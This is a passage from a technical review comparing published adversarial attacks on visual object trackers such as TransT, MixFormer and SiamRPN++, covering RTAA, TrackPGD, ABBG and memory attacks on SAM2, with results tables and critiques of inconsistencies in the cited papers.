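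### RTAA on five trackers

Jia and colleagues chose trackers of different designs. SiamRPN++ and SiamCAR are both Siamese, but SiamCAR predicts boxes without anchors. RT-MDNet classifies candidate patches and DiMP learns a target model, and both update during tracking. TransT is the only transformer. The attack had a budget of ε = 10 and rounded the noise to whole brightness levels. The table gives success scores for three datasets and EAO for VOT2018, with the relative drop in brackets.

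| Tracker | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT | VOT2018 (EAO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.038 (94.5%) | 0.606 → 0.043 (92.9%) | 0.494 → 0.038 (92.3%) | 0.415 → 0.082 (80.2%) |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 → 0.126 (81.9%) | 0.621 → 0.052 (91.6%) | 0.516 → 0.163 (68.4%) | 0.354 → 0.104 (70.6%) |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 → 0.131 (79.6%) | 0.512 → 0.079 (84.6%) | 0.325 → 0.113 (65.2%) | 0.176 → 0.076 (56.8%) |
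| DiMP | 0.686 → 0.064 (90.7%) | 0.646 → 0.051 (92.1%) | 0.560 → 0.131 (76.6%) | 0.412 → 0.089 (78.4%) |
| TransT | 0.689 → 0.164 (76.2%) | 0.679 → 0.170 (75.0%) | 0.654 → 0.148 (77.4%) | 0.287 → 0.090 (68.6%) |

On OTB100 and UAV123, TransT lost the smallest share of its score and kept the highest score under attack. On LaSOT it lost more than every tracker except SiamRPN++, and SiamCAR, which uses correlation, scored slightly higher under attack. The two Siamese trackers' losses on LaSOT were 24 percentage points apart, while those of SiamCAR and TransT were only 9 points apart. Whether a tracker uses correlation or attention would therefore have been a poor predictor of these results.

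Some of the differences may come from the attack. RTAA uses each tracker's own training loss, so the attack differed for each of the five trackers, and a tracker could score well because its loss produces a weak attack. The SiamCAR version combined cross-entropy on the labels with a box loss based on overlap. The TransT version used an overlap loss plus the sum of the coordinate errors. The RT-MDNet version had no box term, and the DiMP version used the loss from which DiMP learns its target model.

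Jia and colleagues also added random noise of the same strength, a control that the reproducibility study lacks. TransT was unusually sensitive to it, losing 14.4% of its score on LaSOT, compared with 6.5% for SiamRPN++, 3.9% for SiamCAR and 1.6% for DiMP. TransT also had the largest loss from random noise on UAV123, at 6.8%, although it was the most robust to RTAA there.

The attack was timed by counting the frames until SiamRPN++ had gone five in a row without touching the target. This took 34 frames on average on OTB100, 87 on UAV123 and 61 on LaSOT, where videos run to thousands of frames. In one-pass evaluation, a tracker that loses its target so early has little chance of scoring much above zero. The attack slowed the tracker from 75 frames a second to 1.8. A single noise pattern, trained in advance and added to every frame, left the speed almost unchanged, but it needed 316 frames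 to make the tracker lose an OTB100 target and lowered the success score to 0.401.

With restarts, the losses were smaller. EAO fell by 45% to 83% across VOT2016, VOT2018 and VOT2019. TransT's VOT accuracy on the 2018 videos fell only slightly, from 0.596 to 0.586, while its failure rate rose from 0.370 to 1.709.

### Noise computed on SiamRPN++

For a black-box test, Jia and colleagues computed noise on SiamRPN++ and added it to the frames shown to the other four trackers. They modified RTAA for this purpose. The sign function makes every pixel change by the same amount, so they replaced it with the gradient itself, suitably scaled, which lets some pixels change more than others. They also kept a running sum of the noise:

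Ĝₜ = Gₜ + δ · Ĝₜ₋₁

Gₜ is the new noise, Ĝₜ is the noise the attack adds to frame t, and δ sets the weight of earlier frames. The table compares the success scores with those under random noise.

| Tracker | OTB100: clean | OTB100: random | OTB100: transferred | LaSOT: clean | LaSOT: random | LaSOT: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.325 | 0.516 | 0.496 | 0.288 |
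| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.325 | 0.312 | 0.268 |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 0.560 | 0.551 | 0.379 |
| TransT | 0.690 | 0.654 | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.435 |

SiamCAR lost 53% of its score on OTB100 and 63% on UAV123, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its similarity to SiamRPN++. TransT lost 16% on OTB100 and 33% on LaSOT. Its LaSOT loss looks about the same as DiMP's, but random noise alone did over 40% of the damage to TransT and only 5% of the damage to DiMP. So the adversarial part of the noise probably hurt DiMP more than TransT.

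The paper has some slips in these results. Its text gives 0.352 for SiamCAR on OTB100, but its table gives 0.325. In a further test, which transferred noise between versions of SiamRPN++ with different backbones, five of the six LaSOT scores are identical to the UAV123 scores. Four of the six are also higher than the clean LaSOT scores, so this is almost certainly a copying error.

### TransT and MixFormer in the *Sensors* study

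The *Sensors* study covers a narrower range of trackers but tests each against three attacks. The table shows scores under attack, again with the relative drop in brackets.

| Dataset and score | Tracker | No attack | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, success | TransT | 0.690 | 0.018 (97.4%) | 0.625 (9.4%) | 0.661 (4.2%) |
| OTB100, success | MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.047 (93.2%) | 0.555 (20.3%) | 0.640 (8.0%) |
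| VOT2018, EAO | TransT | 0.302 | 0.014 (95.4%) | 0.160 (47.0%) | 0.304 (−0.7%) |
| VOT2018, EAO | MixFormer | 0.180 | 0.007 (96.1%) | 0.110 (38.9%) | 0.162 (10.0%) |
| GOT-10k, AO | TransT | 0.720 | 0.046 (93.6%) | 0.529 (26.5%) | 0.702 (2.5%) |
| GOT-10k, AO | MixFormer | 0.716 | 0.048 (93.3%) | 0.554 (22.6%) | 0.680 (5.0%) |

RTAA defeated both trackers on every dataset. Under the IoU attack, TransT lost more than MixFormer on VOT2018 and GOT-10k but less than half as much on OTB100. The OTB100 result fits poorly with the reproducibility study's claim that stronger cross-attention makes a tracker more robust, since MixFormer mixes the two patches much more thoroughly than TransT. CSA also damaged MixFormer more than TransT on all three datasets, which matches the order Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues found on GOT-10k.

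MixFormer's VOT2018 results need some caution. Without any attack, its EAO is only 0.180 and it failed 149 times, compared with 72 times for TransT, yet the two trackers perform similarly on the other datasets. The paper does not explain this difference, and a fault in how MixFormer ran with restarts seems at least as likely as a real weakness.

The failure counts also help show how strong the attack was. Dividing each count by the corresponding VOT robustness score gives about 214, so the score must be the number of failures per hundred frames in a set of about 21,400 frames, although the paper defines it as failures divided by the number of repetitions. Under RTAA, TransT failed 1,278 times, or once every 17 frames, and MixFormer failed 2,208 times, or once every 10. The evaluation waits five frames before each restart, so MixFormer was on the target for only about five frames at a time.

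### The preprint and the published version

The preprint of *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* appeared in May 2024, two months before the journal article. The scores in the tables are the same in both. The article adds a section on defences, a conclusion and a sentence in the abstract that puts "attack success rates" above 90%. That figure is the relative drop in the trackers' scores.

The revision also introduced mistakes. The preprint correctly lists MixFormer's three GOT-10k losses and then TransT's. The article keeps the same six numbers in the same order, but its new wording pairs them by attack. The sentence therefore implies that TransT lost 22.6% under RTAA and 93.6% under the IoU attack, when the true figures are 93.6% and 26.5%. The article also wrongly classes the IoU attack as gradient-based.

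Neither version gives the noise budget, the number of gradient steps, the source of the tracker weights or a link to code.

### Matching tests in different papers

The transformer results overlap in seven places:

| Tracker and attack | Dataset and score | Other paper | *Sensors* study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransT, RTAA | OTB100, success | Jia and colleagues: 0.689 → 0.164 (76.2%) | 0.690 → 0.018 (97.4%) |
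| TransT, RTAA | VOT2018, EAO | Jia and colleagues: 0.287 → 0.090 (68.6%) | 0.302 → 0.014 (95.4%) |
| TransT, RTAA | GOT-10k, AO | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues: 0.723 → 0.048 (93.4%) | 0.720 → 0.046 (93.6%) |
| TransT, IoU attack | GOT-10k, AO | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues: 0.723 → 0.532 (26.4%) | 0.720 → 0.529 (26.5%) |
| TransT, CSA | GOT-10k, AO | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues: 0.723 → 0.679 (6.1%) | 0.720 → 0.702 (2.5%) |
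| MixFormer, IoU attack | GOT-10k, AO | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues: 0.696 → 0.625 (10.2%) | 0.716 → 0.554 (22.6%) |
| MixFormer, CSA | GOT-10k, AO | Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues: 0.696 → 0.638 (8.3%) | 0.716 → 0.680 (5.0%) |

For SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone, there is a second set of measurements from Chen and colleagues, who needed undefended scores as a baseline for their LRR defence:

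| Attack | Dataset and score | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | OTB100, precision | 0.905 → 0.033 (96.4%) | 0.914 → 0.327 (64.2%) |
| RTAA | UAV123, precision | 0.798 → 0.069 (91.4%) | 0.795 → 0.412 (48.2%) |
| RTAA | VOT2019, EAO | 0.287 → 0.093 (67.6%) | 0.277 → 0.080 (71.1%) |
| SPARK | OTB100, precision | 0.905 → 0.575 (36.5%) | 0.914 → 0.698 (23.6%) |
| IoU attack | OTB100, precision | 0.905 → 0.644 (28.8%) | 0.914 → 0.759 (17.0%) |
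| CSA | OTB100, precision | 0.905 → 0.489 (46.0%) | 0.914 → 0.472 (48.4%) |

The clean scores in each pair differ by at most 0.02, so the laboratories were running much the same trackers on the same videos. Most of the disagreement must come from the attacks. CSA gives the closest match on OTB100, which is consistent with this, because its generators are pretrained and leave a researcher few settings to choose.

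### TransT and SiamRPN++ under RTAA

The match between 0.048 and 0.046 for TransT on GOT-10k is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because both scores are close to complete failure, where attacks of quite different strength can give similar averages. The stricter scores are further apart, with TransT's overlap exceeding 0.5 in 1.9% of frames in the reproducibility study and 5.1% in the *Sensors* study.

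TransT did much better in Jia and colleagues' tests on OTB100 and VOT2018 than in the *Sensors* study. Their attack made it fail about once every 59 frames on VOT2018, compared with once every 17 in the *Sensors* study. They invented RTAA, so a faulty implementation on their side is not the obvious explanation.

One possible cause is the size of the noise. Jia and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 10 levels and found that larger limits did more damage. Other implementations may have had looser limits. The pseudocode in the reproducibility study limits what each step adds but not the total. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024), describes RTAA's budget as up to 10 levels "per update". With ten updates per frame, the total could go well past 10. If the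 *Sensors* researchers worked from similar code, their attack would have been stronger than the original at the same nominal setting, but without a stated budget this is a guess.

The loss could matter too. Jia and colleagues built their loss for TransT from its training loss, while the *Sensors* study describes RTAA only in general terms. The attack also shifts and rescales its false boxes by random amounts, but neither paper gives the range of those shifts.

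Results from a single laboratory can also vary. In their later paper, Nokabadi and colleagues ran RTAA on TransT-M, a newer version of TransT that can also predict masks. Its AO on GOT-10k fell from 0.734 to 0.173, whereas TransT's had fallen to 0.048 in their earlier study. TransT-M's score under attack was more than three times as high, either because of a modest change to the tracker or because something in the attack had changed.

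For SiamRPN++, running times may help explain why the attack by Jia and colleagues did more damage than the one by Chen and colleagues. The first ran at 1.8 frames a second, or about 556 milliseconds per frame, and the second took 215 milliseconds per frame, although the tracker alone ran at a similar speed in both laboratories. More gradient steps per frame would explain the extra time and much of the extra damage. Jia and colleagues found that more steps make the attack stronger, but their text does not say how many they used for the main results. The computers also differed, so the times are only a hint.

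A weaker attack cannot be the only explanation, because the two papers nearly agree on VOT2019. The evaluation protocol may explain why they agree there but not in one-pass evaluation. VOT supplies a correct box after every failure, while in one-pass evaluation a lost tracker has to find the target again by luck. If SiamRPN++ failed about as often in both papers' experiments but happened to recover the target more often in one of them, one-pass precision would differ widely and EAO would not.

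Measurements of RTAA's companion defence also differ. The defence estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. Jia and colleagues found that it slightly improved tracking even on clean video, raising SiamRPN++ from 0.287 to 0.294 on VOT2019. When Chen and colleagues ran the code released with the 2020 version, the clean score fell from 0.277 to 0.197, and clean precision on OTB100 fell from 91.4 to 72.0.

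### MixFormer under the IoU attack

Random starting noise probably doesn't explain the gap between 10.2% and 22.6%, even though Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues found that the IoU attack depends on where it begins. The two laboratories' AO scores for TransT under this attack differ by only 0.003, and their SR0.5 and SR0.75 scores agree just as well. If chance could move MixFormer's average over 180 videos by 0.07, such a close match for TransT would be surprising. The match also makes a general difference in the attack's settings unlikely.

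The remaining possibility is a cause specific to MixFormer. Its clean AO was 0.696 in the reproducibility study and 0.716 in the *Sensors* study, and the gap in SR0.75 was larger, at 0.031. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues used weights made for GOT-10k. The *Sensors* researchers may have used other weights or another version of the network.

MixFormer's online template is another possible explanation. MixFormer replaces this template every 200 frames, and the IoU attack submits each frame many times. If the attack code counts every query as a new frame, MixFormer will replace its template far too often and may store noisy patches. TransT has no online template, so the same mistake would not affect it in this way. Neither paper describes how its code handled the template between queries.

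The later paper by Nokabadi and colleagues also reports the 10.2% figure, but this is not a second measurement. All their MixFormer scores under the IoU attack and CSA match the earlier ones to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a fresh run from random noise.

### RTAA on a tracker without candidate labels

The sharpest disagreement is over whether RTAA can be applied to MixFormer. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues mark the attack as not applicable to this tracker, which outputs no candidate labels. The *Sensors* study nevertheless reports results for RTAA on MixFormer from three datasets and calls the attack white-box. It describes RTAA as using both a classification loss and a box loss, but does not say what replaced the candidate labels.

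The simplest way to adapt RTAA would be to drop the classification loss and keep the box loss. Jia and colleagues had dropped the box loss and kept the classification loss for RT-MDNet, but the box loss did more damage than the classification loss on DaSiamRPN.

A box-only attack on MixFormer is easy to work through for one coordinate. Suppose the left edge of the correct box is at 100 and the attack puts the false one at 120. If the loss is the distance between two edges, the attack tries to raise

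L_adv = |x − 100| − |x − 120|

where x is the predicted edge. At x = 101, L_adv is 1 − 19 = −18. If the noise moves the prediction to 115, it rises to 15 − 5 = 10. It reaches its maximum of 20 at x = 120 and stays there for any larger x, so the attack has no reason to push the edge further on this frame. On the next frame, RTAA takes the shifted box as correct and creates a new false box from it, and the error can grow. MixFormer's corner coordinates are differentiable, so the gradient of L_adv reaches the pixels without any candidate labels.

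The *Sensors* researchers could also have treated each position in MixFormer's corner maps as a candidate. A third possibility is that they computed the noise on TransT or another tracker and transferred it, but this is hard to reconcile with the size of the losses. Noise from SiamRPN++ lowered TransT's OTB100 score by only 16%, while MixFormer lost 93% under RTAA.

Later evidence makes the *Sensors* result more believable. Nokabadi and colleagues reduced MixFormer's AO on GOT-10k from 0.696 to 0.002 with an attack that needs only the predicted box, which shows that the tracker's gradients are enough to defeat it.

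It is unclear whether MixFormer and TransT faced the same attack in the *Sensors* study, because MixFormer's score must come from a modified loss that the paper does not describe. Their similar AO scores on GOT-10k (0.048 for MixFormer and 0.046 for TransT) therefore may not mean that the two transformer designs are equally vulnerable.

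## Gradient attacks designed for transformer trackers

In 2024, Nokabadi and colleagues, who also ran the reproducibility study, published two white-box attacks that need no candidate labels. TrackPGD computes its loss from the predicted mask, and ABBG (Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation) computes it from the single predicted box. They presented both at AdvML-Frontiers, a NeurIPS workshop. MixFormer and ROMTrack had lost fairly little performance under the IoU attack and CSA, and ABBG can be used to test whether they also withstand an attacker who uses their gradients.

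### TrackPGD: a loss computed from the mask

TrackPGD adapts SegPGD, an attack on networks that label every pixel of an image. SegPGD splits the usual cross-entropy loss into two parts:

L_SegPGD = [(1 − λ) · L_pos + λ · L_neg] / HW

L_pos covers the pixels that the network still labels correctly, L_neg covers those it already labels incorrectly, and HW is the number of pixels. The weight λ changes from step to step. Separating the two groups helps because incorrectly labelled pixels tend to produce larger gradients, although perturbing them further does little to strengthen the attack.

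Nokabadi and colleagues had to solve two problems to use this loss on trackers. A tracker's mask has only two labels, object and background, and the object usually covers a small part of the image.

For the two labels, they use a difference loss. M is the predicted mask, with a probability for each pixel. G is the "correct" mask, for which the attack uses the tracker's own prediction on the previous frame, and 1 − G is the same mask with object and background swapped:

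L_Δ = L_SegPGD(M, G) − L_SegPGD(M, 1 − G)

Raising L_Δ makes the prediction fit the correct labels worse and the swapped labels better, much as RTAA does with its candidate labels.

The benefit is easiest to see with plain cross-entropy, without SegPGD's weights. If the network gives an object pixel a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 for the correct label and 4.6 for the swapped one, a difference of about −4.6. For any probability p, the difference is

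−ln p + ln(1 − p) = −ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the negative of the pixel's raw score, the number the network converts into a probability. If the noise lowers the raw score by one, the difference rises by one, however confident the network was. Plain cross-entropy would rise by less than 0.02 for this pixel. The difference loss therefore keeps a strong gradient on confident pixels, which the attack most needs to change.

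Nokabadi and colleagues tested the two halves of the loss L_Δ on DAVIS2016, a video segmentation dataset. Before the attack, MixFormerM's masks had a mean overlap of 85.8% with the annotated masks. The first half alone lowered the overlap to 52.9%, the second half alone to 37.3%, and both together to 30.3%.

The second problem is the small number of object pixels. An object of 50 by 50 pixels covers less than 4% of a 256-pixel search region, so an average over all pixels mostly describes the background. TrackPGD borrows two remedies from the training of segmentation networks. One is the focal loss, which here multiplies L_Δ by two factors:

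L_focal = α (1 − p_t)^γ L_Δ

The weight α differs between object and background and can make each object pixel count for more. Here p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and γ is a constant. The factor (1 − p_t)^γ suits training better than attacking because it emphasises pixels that the network gets wrong. With γ = 2, it is 0.81 for a pixel with p_t = 0.1 but only 0.0001 for one with p_t = 0.99, whose prediction the attack still has to change.

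The other remedy is a dice loss, which Nokabadi and colleagues write as

L_dice = 1 − 2 · overlap(M, G)

Overlap excludes pixels outside both masks, so a small object counts as much as a large one. The complete loss is a weighted sum of L_focal and L_dice.

On DAVIS2016, the focal term did more damage than the dice term. With the focal term alone, changing its coefficient from 0.1 to 10,000 moved the scores of MixFormerM and TransT-SEG by less than half a percentage point. If the attack takes signed steps, as attacks of this type normally do, multiplying the whole loss by a constant should change nothing, so these small differences probably reflect variation between runs. Few papers on tracking attacks report this variation.

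Nokabadi and colleagues chose the two coefficients separately for each tracker, and even whether each step should follow or oppose the gradient. This strengthens the attack, but it also means the trackers did not face identical attacks.

### AlphaRefine and the untouched tracking network

MixFormerM and OSTrackSTS, the mask-producing version of OSTrack, each use one network to track the object and another, AlphaRefine, to draw the mask. Nokabadi and colleagues tested both trackers on VOT2022. The table gives scores for masks, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column comes from a run without restarts.

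| Tracker | Attack | EAO | VOT accuracy | VOT robustness | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormerM | none | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| MixFormerM | IoU attack | 0.36 (39.1%) | 0.66 (17.3%) | 0.68 (23.1%) | 0.51 (29%) |
| MixFormerM | TrackPGD | 0.02 (96.9%) | 0.20 (75.4%) | 0.08 (91.1%) | 0.06 (91.7%) |
| OSTrackSTS | none | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| OSTrackSTS | IoU attack | 0.31 (47.5%) | 0.71 (8.1%) | 0.60 (30.9%) | 0.48 (27.9%) |
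| OSTrackSTS | TrackPGD | 0.23 (60.3%) | 0.31 (59.7%) | 0.86 (0.8%) | 0.27 (59.1%) |

The paper prints 15.4% for MixFormerM's loss of AUC under the IoU attack, but a fall from 0.72 to 0.51 is 29%.

TrackPGD adds noise only to the image that AlphaRefine receives. The tracking network, which contains all the attention layers that compare the template with the search region, receives a clean search region. The results therefore show that AlphaRefine is easy to fool, but they do not test the attention layers of MixFormer or OSTrack.

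OSTrackSTS's scores fit this arrangement well. TrackPGD ruined its masks but hardly ever made it lose the target. The IoU attack instead reduced its VOT accuracy slightly and its VOT robustness greatly.

MixFormerM's result is harder to explain because its VOT robustness fell by 91% even though its tracking network also had clean input. VOT counts a failure when the overlap stays below a threshold for several frames, and this test computes overlap from the mask. A bad enough mask can therefore count as a lost target even when the tracking network's box is still in the right place. MixFormerM's masks under attack were worse than those of OSTrackSTS, so they may have fallen below the threshold more often. MixFormerM's code might also use the mask to place the next search region, which would spread the damage to the tracking network. Recording the tracking network's boxes during the attack would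 show which explanation is correct, but Nokabadi and colleagues report only mask scores for these two trackers. In either case, the gap between 96.9% and 60.3% is not evidence that OSTrack's attention is more robust than MixFormer's.

TransT-SEG is a more informative victim because a single network predicts its boxes and masks, so the noise passes through its attention layers. On GOT-10k, TrackPGD lowered the AO of its boxes from 0.719 to 0.139, close to the 0.127 under RTAA and 0.120 under SPARK. The gap was wider on UAV123, where success fell from 0.670 to 0.135 under TrackPGD, 0.058 under RTAA and 0.050 under SPARK. A loss computed from the mask can thus degrade the predicted boxes as well, though less than a loss aimed at the boxes.

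Nokabadi and colleagues also attacked RTS, a discriminative tracker without a transformer that predicts a mask for the whole frame. On GOT-10k, the AO of RTS fell by 60%, from 0.736 to 0.292, while that of TransT-SEG fell by 81%. On UAV123, success fell by 36% for RTS and 80% for TransT-SEG. The transformer tracker lost more on both datasets, but the two trackers differ in many other ways, and TrackPGD used different coefficients for each.

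### ABBG: one predicted box and 1,024 false ones

ABBG needs only the final box, so it can run on trackers that draw no mask. It resembles the box-only version of RTAA that would be the simplest way to attack MixFormer. From the predicted box, with position (x, y), width w and height h, Nokabadi and colleagues generate 1,024 false boxes:

xᵢ\* = x + T_xᵢ, yᵢ\* = y + T_yᵢ

wᵢ\* = w · sᵢ, hᵢ\* = h · sᵢ

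At every step, the attack draws new offsets T between 0.1 and 0.4 and new scales s between 0.7 and 0.9. The offsets are presumably fractions rather than pixels, although the paper does not define their unit. If they are fractions of the box width, a predicted box 100 pixels wide produces false boxes 70 to 90 pixels wide, shifted by 10 to 40 pixels. Because the offsets are all positive and the scales all below 1, every false box is smaller than the predicted one and shifted towards the same corner of the image.

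The attack then keeps the false boxes that overlap most with the predicted one. A fixed overlap threshold could exclude every box, leaving none to compute a loss from, so ABBG recalculates the threshold from the current overlaps at each step. Nokabadi and colleagues set it at "80% of all adversarial bounding boxes", which could mean the attack keeps the 819 boxes with the most overlap or only the top 205.

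The loss adds up the distances between the predicted box and the false boxes that remain:

L_ABBG = Σ ℓ(b_pred, bᵢ\*)

The function ℓ is the smooth L1 distance, which is half the squared difference for small differences and grows linearly for large ones. The attack backpropagates this loss to the search region and changes the pixels in ten steps, with ε = 10. Nokabadi and colleagues do not state whether the steps raise or lower the loss. Either could disturb the tracker, since lowering the loss would draw the prediction towards the false boxes and raising it would push the prediction away from them.

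This works only if the attack treats the false boxes as fixed numbers during backpropagation. If they moved with the prediction, the horizontal difference would be x − (x + T) = −T regardless of the pixels.

The number of false boxes probably matters less than it seems. Suppose the predicted x is 0.40 and three false boxes have x at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. In the squared part of the smooth L1 distance, the derivative of the loss with respect to x is

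(0.40 − 0.50) + (0.40 − 0.55) + (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.45 = 3 · (0.40 − 0.55)

This is three times the derivative for one false box at the average position, 0.55. The factor of three would not change a signed step. By the same arithmetic, hundreds of false boxes would have much the same effect as one box at their average position. Nokabadi and colleagues report no test with fewer boxes.

### Near-zero scores for MixFormer and ROMTrack

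On GOT-10k, ABBG lowered MixFormer's AO from 0.696 to 0.002 and ROMTrack's from 0.729 to 0.006, while the IoU attack lowered them only to 0.625 and 0.597. An AO of 0.002 means the overlaps in a 100-frame video add up to 0.2, less than MixFormer normally achieves on one frame, so the attack must have made the tracker lose its target almost immediately in nearly every video.

ROMTrack's non-differentiable choice of the highest-scoring position clearly gave it little protection. No gradient passes through this choice, so a gradient from the box coordinates can directly reach only the size and the small position correction at the chosen point. Nokabadi and colleagues do not examine how the tracker failed, but the noise may have disturbed the score map as a side effect, or a wrongly sized box may have led to a badly cropped search region on the next frame.

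TransT-M is the only tracker in the ABBG paper on which all four white-box attacks ran. The table gives its scores under each attack, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and attacked search regions on VOT2022; higher values mean fainter noise.

| Attack | GOT-10k, AO | VOT2022, EAO | UAV123, success | UAV123, precision | SSIM |
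|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.734 | 0.542 | 0.697 | 0.893 | – |
| TrackPGD | 0.388 (47.1%) | 0.172 (68.3%) | 0.264 (62.1%) | 0.441 (50.6%) | 64.0% |
| RTAA | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.052 (90.4%) | 0.083 (88.1%) | 0.120 (86.6%) | 60.1% |
| SPARK | 0.116 (84.2%) | 0.009 (98.3%) | 0.056 (92.0%) | 0.068 (92.4%) | 94.4% |
| ABBG | 0.027 (96.3%) | 0.007 (98.7%) | 0.024 (96.6%) | 0.079 (91.2%) | 89.5% |

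The paper reports success drops on UAV123 of 57.79% for RTAA and 26.12% for TrackPGD, but the scores in the same table imply drops of 88.1% and 62.1%. Using the implied drops keeps the attacks in the same order but reduces ABBG's lead over RTAA from 39 percentage points to about 8.

ABBG did more damage than RTAA and TrackPGD with much fainter noise, so stronger perturbation cannot explain its advantage over them. SPARK's noise was fainter still, and it lowered EAO on VOT2022 almost as much as ABBG did. The noise was measured only on TransT-M, so these results do not show how visible the attack was on MixFormer and ROMTrack.

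On UAV123, precision was more than three times the success score under ABBG but nearly equal to it under SPARK. ABBG's false boxes are all smaller than the predicted box, so the attack may sometimes shrink the box and leave its centre near the target, which would lower success more than precision.

TrackPGD's results depend heavily on the version of TransT. It removed 81% of TransT-SEG's AO on GOT-10k but only 47% of TransT-M's. Nokabadi and colleagues list coefficients for TransT-SEG but none for TransT-M, so poorly chosen settings could explain part of the gap.

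### No Siamese tracker in the ABBG tests

Nokabadi and colleagues tested ABBG on only three trackers, all transformers, although nothing in the method rules out Siamese or discriminative trackers. SiamRPN++ also returns one box with differentiable coordinates. The near-zero scores show that MixFormer and ROMTrack are fragile under white-box attack, but not that they are more fragile than Siamese trackers, which RTAA also brings close to zero.

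In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed a physical attack on drones that use either transformer or Siamese trackers. They used gradients to create a pattern for an umbrella that a person holds up towards a drone. The pattern makes the drone's tracker draw a box that is too small, so the drone flies closer as if the person had moved away. They optimised patterns for MixFormer and for SiamRPN with three different backbones, and compared them with a photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella.

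A frame counts as a success if the box is small enough, lies within the umbrella and has a high enough confidence score. The table gives the percentage of successful frames, averaged over a range of thresholds for size and confidence.

| Test | MixFormer | SiamRPN, AlexNet | SiamRPN, ResNet | SiamRPN, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photograph | 46.3 | 37.2 | 24.9 | 35.5 |
| optimised pattern, same people and places | 78.7 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
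| optimised pattern, new places | 85.9 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| optimised pattern, new people | 40.4 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 54.5 |
| optimised pattern, both new | 34.1 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 26.0 |

MixFormer was the easiest to fool when the pattern had been designed with videos of the same people, but the hardest when the people were new and the places familiar. When both were new, the pattern fooled MixFormer more often than it fooled two of the three SiamRPN versions. MixFormer was also fooled most often by the plain photograph, which involves no gradients. Each row of Xie and colleagues' results comes from only six or seven test videos, so the results do not establish that either design is generally weaker.

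### Attacks on gates and memory

Since 2024, transformer trackers have gained components that MixFormer and ROMTrack lack, and newer attacks use them. Some drone trackers, for example, save time by skipping layers when a frame looks easy. A small gate before each skippable layer computes a raw score and runs the layer only if the score is high enough. An attack can use the gradient of the raw score, since the on-or-off decision has no useful gradient.

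Liang and colleagues use those raw scores as an attack proxy. They train a noise generator to lower

L_path = average of η · l_adv, over all gates and frames

where l_adv is a gate's raw score on the attacked frame. The sign η is +1 if the gate ran its layer on the clean frame and −1 if it skipped it. A gate with a clean raw score of 2 contributes 2 to the average, and lowering that contribution below zero makes it skip a layer it would have run. A gate with a clean raw score of −1 contributes 1, and lowering that below zero makes it run a layer it would have skipped.

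The full attack also includes losses that disturb the features and flatten the tracker's response map. With a budget of about 6.4 brightness levels, it lowered the success score of AVTrack, a layer-skipping transformer, from 65.0 to 8.2 on the drone dataset DTB70. Without L_path, the score fell only to 35.9, so reversing the gates accounted for much of the damage. The score of LGTrack, which has gates on only three layers, fell from 65.1 to 37.6 under the full attack.

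In the SAM-based trackers that dominate recent mask challenges, attacks can target a different component, the memory. SAM2, the video version of the Segment Anything Model, stores features from earlier frames in this memory and uses them to find the object in the next frame. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) describes DistractAttack, which attacks the memory to try to make the tracker confuse the object with others in the scene.

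DistractAttack runs the tracker on clean and attacked video in parallel. It searches for distractors, which are regions that resemble the target, are covered by the tracker's rejected masks, or lie outside the target and draw attention during the attack. It stores a small set of these distractors' features. Its loss has three parts, which remove the predicted mask from the target, move the mask onto the distractors, and make the target's features resemble those of the distractors.

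Gebremedhin and colleagues tested a single noise pattern for each video, applied to every frame with ε = 8. It lowered SAM2's tracking quality, a score between 0 and 1, from 0.836 to 0.420. Using only the part of the loss that removes the mask lowered the score to 0.631. Under the same conditions, SegPGD, the basis of TrackPGD, lowered it only to 0.735. These results fit the pattern of OSTrackSTS under TrackPGD, where a loss aimed at the mask damaged the object's outline more than the tracking. They are not a direct test of TrackPGD, which computes new noise for each frame and uses a different loss.

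Adding noise to only the first frame was far more damaging, reducing tracking quality to 0.076 at ε = 4. The attacker could fit this noise to one image, whereas the other pattern had to work on a whole video, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of the first frame. The figures still suggest that a tracker's record of the first frame, which limits drift when the frame is clean, can make an error persist for the rest of the video if the frame is corrupted.

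### Inapplicable attacks and the claim of robustness

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues had concluded that newer transformers with stronger cross-attention were more robust, while also calling for attacks better suited to them. The results of ABBG support a different reading of the earlier evidence:

1. RTAA and SPARK could not run on MixFormer and ROMTrack in their published form, so the study had only black-box results for these trackers.
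2. A small loss under a black-box attack does not imply a small loss under a white-box attack.
3. An attacker can compute a loss from any differentiable output, so a white-box attack on these trackers was possible.
4. The absence of white-box damage therefore reflected an absence of tests, and it was not evidence of robustness.

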